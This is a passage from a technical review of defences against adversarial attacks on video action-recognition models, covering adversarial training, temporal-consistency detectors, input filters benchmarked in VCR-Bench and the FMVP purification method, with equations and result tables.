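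Wang and colleagues' overfitting experiment cannot resolve this either, because it tracked accuracy during training under FGSM, the single-step attack. Catastrophic overfitting produces models that resist this attack, so the experiment could miss the overfitting. Tracking accuracy under a well-tuned PGD attack would be a better test.

### Later training methods

In the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues apply adversarial training to a mixture of experts, a model in which a small network called a router sends each video to one of several larger networks, the experts. Their method attacks the router, the weaker experts and the complete model in turn, and penalises large changes in output relative to the change in input. At 14/255 on UCF-101, accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.6%, compared with 15.8% for a mixture with ordinary adversarial training. They cite VFAT-WS but do not compare their method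 with it.

Their attacks also show that standard tests can greatly overestimate robustness. At 8/255, the mixture trained with ordinary adversarial training kept 19.2% accuracy under PGD and 21.4% under AutoAttack, but only 6.2% under an attack on the router and the full model together. A mixture trained with AAT fell from 22.2% under AutoAttack to zero. VFAT-WS has no router to exploit, but nobody has designed an attack specifically for it, so its AutoAttack scores are upper limits on its robustness.

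Part of the new attack's strength came from adjusting the step size for each frame according to the size of that frame's loss gradient, whereas ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout. This adjustment alone lowered the conventionally trained mixture's accuracy at 8/255 from 22.1% to 18.8%.

In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Poulaei and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to a different task, detecting unusual events in video. Training labels for this task often show only whether a video contains an anomaly, not which frames contain it, and attacks based on such labels are too weak for effective training. To get exact labels for individual frames, the researchers create artificial anomalies by distorting regions of normal videos, keeping the distortion consistent over time. Their method improved overall AUC under attack by an average of 71.0% over earlier methods, but they did not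 design it to test which frequencies matter.

Independent evidence on VFAT-WS is still missing. The 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues covers ten defences, all of which alter the input and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. Adding adversarially trained models would let researchers compare VFAT-WS with PGD training under the same attacks, ideally including low-frequency and flickering perturbations.

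## Detecting, filtering and purifying attacked videos

A defender can inspect or clean a video before classifying it, instead of retraining the classifier. This works only if attacked videos differ from clean ones in a way the defender can find. If attacks depended on fine detail, blurring each frame would remove them. If they depended on making neighbouring frames inconsistent, a detector could expose them by predicting each frame from the ones before it.

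### Predicting a frame from its neighbours

Optical flow is an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between two frames. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*, used it to build a detector. AdvIT moves the pixels of an earlier frame along the estimated flow, which gives a prediction of the current frame. It then runs the model on both the real and the predicted frame, and flags the real one if the outputs disagree. For action recognition, it predicts all the frames of a clip and compares the two sets of class probabilities, p and q, with a symmetric divergence:

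$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

In its first tests, AdvIT achieved an AUC of 100% for semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel, and at least 97% for pose estimation and object detection. Stronger attacks were somewhat harder to detect. In object detection, with one earlier frame to predict from, AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% as the perturbation limit rose from 2 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, but with five earlier frames it stayed above 95%.

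AdvIT worked even when its predicted frames were inaccurate. When Xiao and colleagues added random errors to the flow, the typical error of the predicted frames in segmentation rose from about 0.05 to 0.16, but AUC stayed at 100%. Detection also worked when the earlier frames were under attack. This is likely because a perturbation fitted to one frame stops working once its pixels have moved. If so, AdvIT detects fragile perturbations, whether or not they make the footage less consistent.

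An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that produces the same wrong output on the real frame and on the predictions. Xiao and colleagues tried this, averaging over random errors in the flow, and report almost unchanged detection rates. But their attacker optimised only the current frame, which could influence the predictions only through the estimated flow, because their pixels come from earlier frames. An attacker who optimised all the frames together could also change those pixels directly.

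An attacker could also target the motion estimate. Ranjan et al. (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, found that flow networks with an encoder-decoder design, the kind AdvIT used, are very sensitive to attack. Networks that work from coarse to fine resolution were less affected.

Some perturbations survive the prediction without any special effort. Let W be the operation that moves the previous frame's pixels along a given flow, and suppose the attack adds a uniform tint δ to each frame. Moving the pixels of a uniform tint changes nothing, so

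$$W(x_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1}) = Wx_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1}.$$

The predicted frame carries the previous frame's tint at full strength, so its tint differs from the real frame's only by how much the tint has changed since the previous frame. That change is small if the tint varies slowly.

Xiao and colleagues tested action recognition only with an attack that alters a few frames, on a network that classifies frames one by one and combines them with a recurrent layer. Mumcu and Yilmaz later tested AdvIT, the motion-based detector, on four newer models. They compared it with a detector that checks whether shuffling the frames changes the prediction, and with two versions of their own detector, VLAD. VLAD compares the action model's output with that of CLIP, which matches the frames to the names of the actions. The table gives the range of AUCs over the four models.

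| Attack | AdvIT | Shuffling | VLAD, original probabilities | VLAD, predicted class set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84–97% | 21–99% | 97–99% | 93–97% |
| FGSM (single step) | 38–51% | 40–92% | 76–87% | 84–95% |
| One frame | 37–58% | 50–91% | 57–80% | 88–94% |
| Flicker | 25–54% | 60–65% | 27–60% | 87–91% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | 74% | 91% |

AdvIT reliably detected only PGD. FGSM also perturbs every frame in fine detail, so the gap in detection probably has more to do with the models' confidence than with temporal consistency. PGD made the models highly confident in the wrong class, whereas FGSM gave the wrong class an average probability of only 0.23 to 0.66. When a model spreads its probability over many classes, the divergence between two predictions tends to be small even if their top classes differ.

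The two versions of VLAD support this explanation. The second version treats the predicted class as certain, which removes the effect of low confidence. Its AUC against flicker on the transformer MViT was 87%, up from 27% for the first version. Mumcu and Yilmaz did not make the same change to AdvIT, so AdvIT may detect more attacks than these figures suggest. Their attackers targeted only the action models and did not try to evade the detectors.

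*Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) presents another early method, which tries to repair attacked videos as well as detect them. It combines a check on adjacent frames with two denoisers, one working within frames and one across time. According to *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020), the temporal denoiser rebuilds attacked frames from clean neighbours and was tested only against black-box attacks. If an attack alters every frame, the denoiser has no clean neighbours to use.

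### What blur and a temporal median remove

A Gaussian blur weakens fine detail in each frame. If B is the blur and f the classifier, the gradient available to an attacker who knows about the blur is

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(Bx)\big)=B^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z)\big)\Big|_{z=Bx}.$$

The factor Bᵀ weakens the gradient at the frequencies the blur removes, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves towards broader patterns, which pass through the blur.

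A temporal median replaces each pixel value with the middle value from neighbouring frames at the same position. It behaves quite differently from a blur over time. The next table compares a three-frame median with a three-frame average on perturbations of a motionless scene, again treating the last frame as next to the first.

| Perturbation over eight frames | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Unchanged | Unchanged |
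| Positive for four frames, then negative for four | Unchanged | Weaker beside the jumps |
| Alternating at every frame | Sign reversed, full strength | Sign reversed, one-third strength |
| Present in one frame only | Removed | One-third strength, spread over three frames |

In the alternating pattern, each frame's two neighbours have the opposite sign, so the median of the three does too. The median filter therefore reverses the sign of the fastest possible flicker without weakening it. It is effective against isolated changes, such as a perturbation of a single frame, but it is not a low-pass filter.

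### Input filters in VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues tested both filters in VCR-Bench, along with several other ways of altering the input. They used a fixed random set of 100 Kinetics-400 videos and gave white-box attacks 20 steps at ε = 8/255. Where they could compute or approximate gradients through a defence, they used adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. Their table of defences does not mark which results come from adaptive attacks.

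The table below gives robust accuracy, averaged over models, for four of the seven reported attacks. The image-quality attack comes from Korhonen and You's work on fooling models that rate image quality. The last attack shifts pixels instead of changing their values.

| Defence | I-FGSM | Momentum I-FGSM | Image-quality attack | Pixel-shifting attack | Implied clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
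| None | 5.2% | 7.8% | 9.2% | 67.0% | 74% |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2% | 9.5% | 34.7% | 61.8% | 68% |
| Temporal median | 3.8% | 4.8% | 8.7% | 61.8% | 70% |
| Frame shuffling | 5.3% | 8.8% | 24.9% | 67.2% | 74% |
| Flip | 5.5% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 66.6% | 74% |
| Crop and resize | 9.2% | 16.1% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 74% |
| Rotation | 14.0% | 22.5% | 58.0% | 63.5% | 69% |

The last column is an estimate. If an attack never corrects a wrong answer, robust accuracy R and success rate S are related by

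$$R = A\,(1-S),$$

where A is the accuracy on clean videos with the defence in place. The four attacks give nearly the same A for each defence.

Blurring the videos lowered clean accuracy by about six points and gave no protection against I-FGSM. Either the attack was adaptive and broader patterns were enough to fool the models, or it was not and ordinary perturbations still worked after blurring. Both possibilities count against the idea that attacks need fine detail. However, Plinskiy and colleagues do not give the width of the blur, and a narrow one would leave much of the detail in place.

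Robust accuracy under I-FGSM was slightly lower with the temporal median than with no defence, partly because clean accuracy was also lower. A median can let rapid flicker through, so this result is weak evidence about whether attacks depend on high temporal frequencies. A moving average over frames would be a better test.

Rotation gave the most protection against I-FGSM, although the attack still fooled the models on 79% of the videos they had classified correctly. Rotation probably helps by moving the perturbation away from the pixel positions it was fitted to, much as shuffling moves it to the wrong positions in time. This assumes that the attack did not fully account for the rotation. Smoothing is a less likely explanation, because rotating a frame turns the perturbation with the picture and leaves it about as fine as before. Rotation blurs the frame slightly, since the rotated pixels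 no longer fall on the original grid, but blur by itself did not help.

The image-quality attack seems to be fragile under many kinds of change. Blur raised accuracy from 9.2% to 34.7%, but this alone does not show that the attack relies on fine detail. Rotation and cropping, which preserve much more of the detail, raised accuracy to well over 50%, and shuffling raised it to 24.9% without changing the contents of any frame.

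### Why shuffling did so much worse than in 2021

Shuffling looked far more effective when Hwang and colleagues introduced it. Under ordinary I-FGSM with the same budget of 8/255, their models kept 92.0% accuracy for I3D, 87.2% for SlowFast, 62.2% for ir-CSN and 21.1% for X3D, so the budget does not explain the 5.3% in VCR-Bench.

Averaging predictions over ten shuffles also explains little of the gap. With a single shuffle, accuracy at 4/255 was still 92.2%, 87.8%, 67.8% and 37.5%. Clean accuracy was 100% in the 2021 tests but about 74% in VCR-Bench. This difference could account for roughly 26 points of the gap, but most of the gap would remain for I3D and SlowFast.

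The choice of models may matter more. VCR-Bench has published individual results for 19 models, and none of the four that Hwang and colleagues used is among them. One of the 19, TSN, classifies frames separately and averages the scores, so the order of the frames doesn't affect its answer. Hwang and colleagues also tuned the amount of shuffling separately for each model.

The most likely explanation is that the attacks in VCR-Bench took the shuffling into account. Such attacks had already reduced accuracy to 6.2% or less in the 2021 tests. *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop with C3D on UCF-101. Shuffling restored the correct label for 74% of the videos on which PGD had fooled the model, but for only 6% under an adaptive attack. The VideoPure tests described earlier followed the same pattern. VCR-Bench includes all four original models, so running them with and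 without adaptive attacks could test this explanation.

### Differences between models

Plinskiy and colleagues found large differences between classifiers, which clean accuracy does not explain. The table shows seven of the 19, averaged over attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 80.0% | 49.5% | 40.4% |
| TSM | 63.1% | 54.9% | 28.5% |
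| TSN | 67.8% | 58.4% | 28.2% |
| TSM with non-local layers | 62.6% | 64.2% | 22.4% |
| UniFormerV2 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 27.0% |
| C2D | 66.9% | 69.2% | 20.6% |
| R(2+1)D | 47.0% | 76.9% | 10.8% |

The results suggest that robustness depends less on whether a model is convolutional or a transformer than on how it combines evidence from different frames. The two versions of TSM come closest to a controlled comparison. TSM passes some features between neighbouring frames. Adding non-local layers, which connect distant positions, raised the attack success rate by nine points but barely changed clean accuracy.

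Other pairs fit less well. TSN and C2D both apply two-dimensional filters to each frame and pool the results over time, yet their attack success rates differ by 11 points. TSN was also among the more robust models, although it combines frames in one of the simplest ways. With only 100 videos, the success rate of one attack on one model has a standard error of about five or six points, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

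TAdaFormer's lead is larger, but the attacks may have needed more steps. They averaged 18.9 steps on this model, near the white-box limit of 20, and left larger distortions than on any other model. Plinskiy and colleagues caution that a good score may mean the attack stopped too early.

### Purification with a frequency-weighted loss

A purifier uses a generative model to remove a perturbation before classification. FMVP, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, first replaces a random part of the video's pixel values with noise. A 3D network then turns this mixture, x₀, into an estimate of the clean video, x₁. In training, the network sees points on the straight line between the two,

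$$x_s=(1-s)\,x_0+s\,x_1, \qquad 0\le s\le 1,$$

and learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀. To purify a video, it starts from the mixture and takes about ten small steps in the predicted directions.

If each value of a perturbation δ survives the masking with probability ρ, the average remainder is ρδ, so the masking shrinks every frequency component by the same factor on average. In training, ρ varied between 0.2 and 0.6.

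Tang and colleagues believe that adversarial noise lies mainly at high frequencies, and they added a loss term meant to suppress it. This term compares the spatial spectra of the predicted and correct directions within each frame, so temporal frequency plays no part in it. An error at distance d from the lowest frequency has the weight

$$w(d)=e^{-5d}+0.1,$$

which falls from 1.1 to about 0.1. The term therefore makes high-frequency errors cheaper than low-frequency ones, which encourages accurate broad shapes more than it discourages leftover fine noise.

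Its influence on training is also small. The main loss is an ordinary squared error, which by Parseval's identity weights all frequencies equally. With the frequency term's coefficient of 0.2, the combined weight is at most

$$1+0.2\,w(d)^2,$$

or 1.24 at the lowest frequency and 1.00 at the highest. The formula for d also measures distance from one corner of the spectrum, although the last row of coefficients represents waves as slow as those in the second. As written, it gives about half of the low-frequency coefficients the small weight intended for high ones.

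Tang and colleagues trained three versions of FMVP: one on PGD attacks, one on Carlini–Wagner (CW) attacks and one on random noise. CW searches for a very small perturbation that changes the label. The table shows how often each version restored the correct label to videos that had fooled the C3D classifier, averaged over UCF-101 and HMDB-51.

| Training | PGD | CW | DiffHammer (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
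| PGD attacks | 87.5% | 81.0% | 22.0% |
| CW attacks | 78.5% | 89.5% | 17.5% |
| Random noise | 83.5% | 85.5% | 32.0% |

The best results in the three columns come from three different versions of the purifier. In the PGD and CW tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not the purifier. DiffHammer, which accounts for the purifier and averages over its random choices, reduced even the best version to 32.0%. The other purifiers in the comparison did worse, at 8.5% to 14%.

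Even 32.0% may overstate FMVP's robustness, because the attacker worked with an approximation of the defence. To save memory, Tang and colleagues computed the attacker's gradients through four purification steps, while the final test used ten. An attack with more accurate gradients might have found stronger perturbations.

The ablation gives little support to the high-frequency explanation. Without masking or the frequency term, the purifier restored 79.0% of videos under PGD and 80.5% under CW. The frequency term alone raised these figures to 80.0% and 81.0%, gains within sampling error for a test of this size. Masking alone raised the PGD figure to 84.0%. Under DiffHammer, the purifier restored 24.0% with masking alone and 16.0% with the frequency term alone. The full method did better than either, but its figures come from the best version for each attack, so it is hard to tell how much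 combining the two contributed.

Tang and colleagues also compared power spectra before and after each attack. PGD visibly raised high-frequency power, as its sign steps would tend to do. CW barely changed the spectrum and still fooled the classifier, so a detector that relied only on extra high-frequency power would probably miss it. FMVP can also detect attacks by measuring the size of the change its network predicts at the start of purification. Its AUC was 98% for PGD and 79% for CW.

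VCR-Bench could provide an independent comparison of purifiers. It already includes VideoPure, which combines the classifier's predictions on several intermediate results of a diffusion model by voting, and FreqPure, which works in the frequency domain. It also includes JPEG compression and randomized smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of a video. None of the four appears in the published table of defences.

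Adaptive tests of purifiers are slow because every attack step has to run the purifier and backpropagate through it. The slowest diffusion purifier that Tang and colleagues timed took 36 seconds per video, while FMVP took 1.4 seconds. At 36 seconds per video, running 20 attack steps on 100 videos for each of 19 models would take about 380 hours on one graphics card, not including the time to compute gradients.
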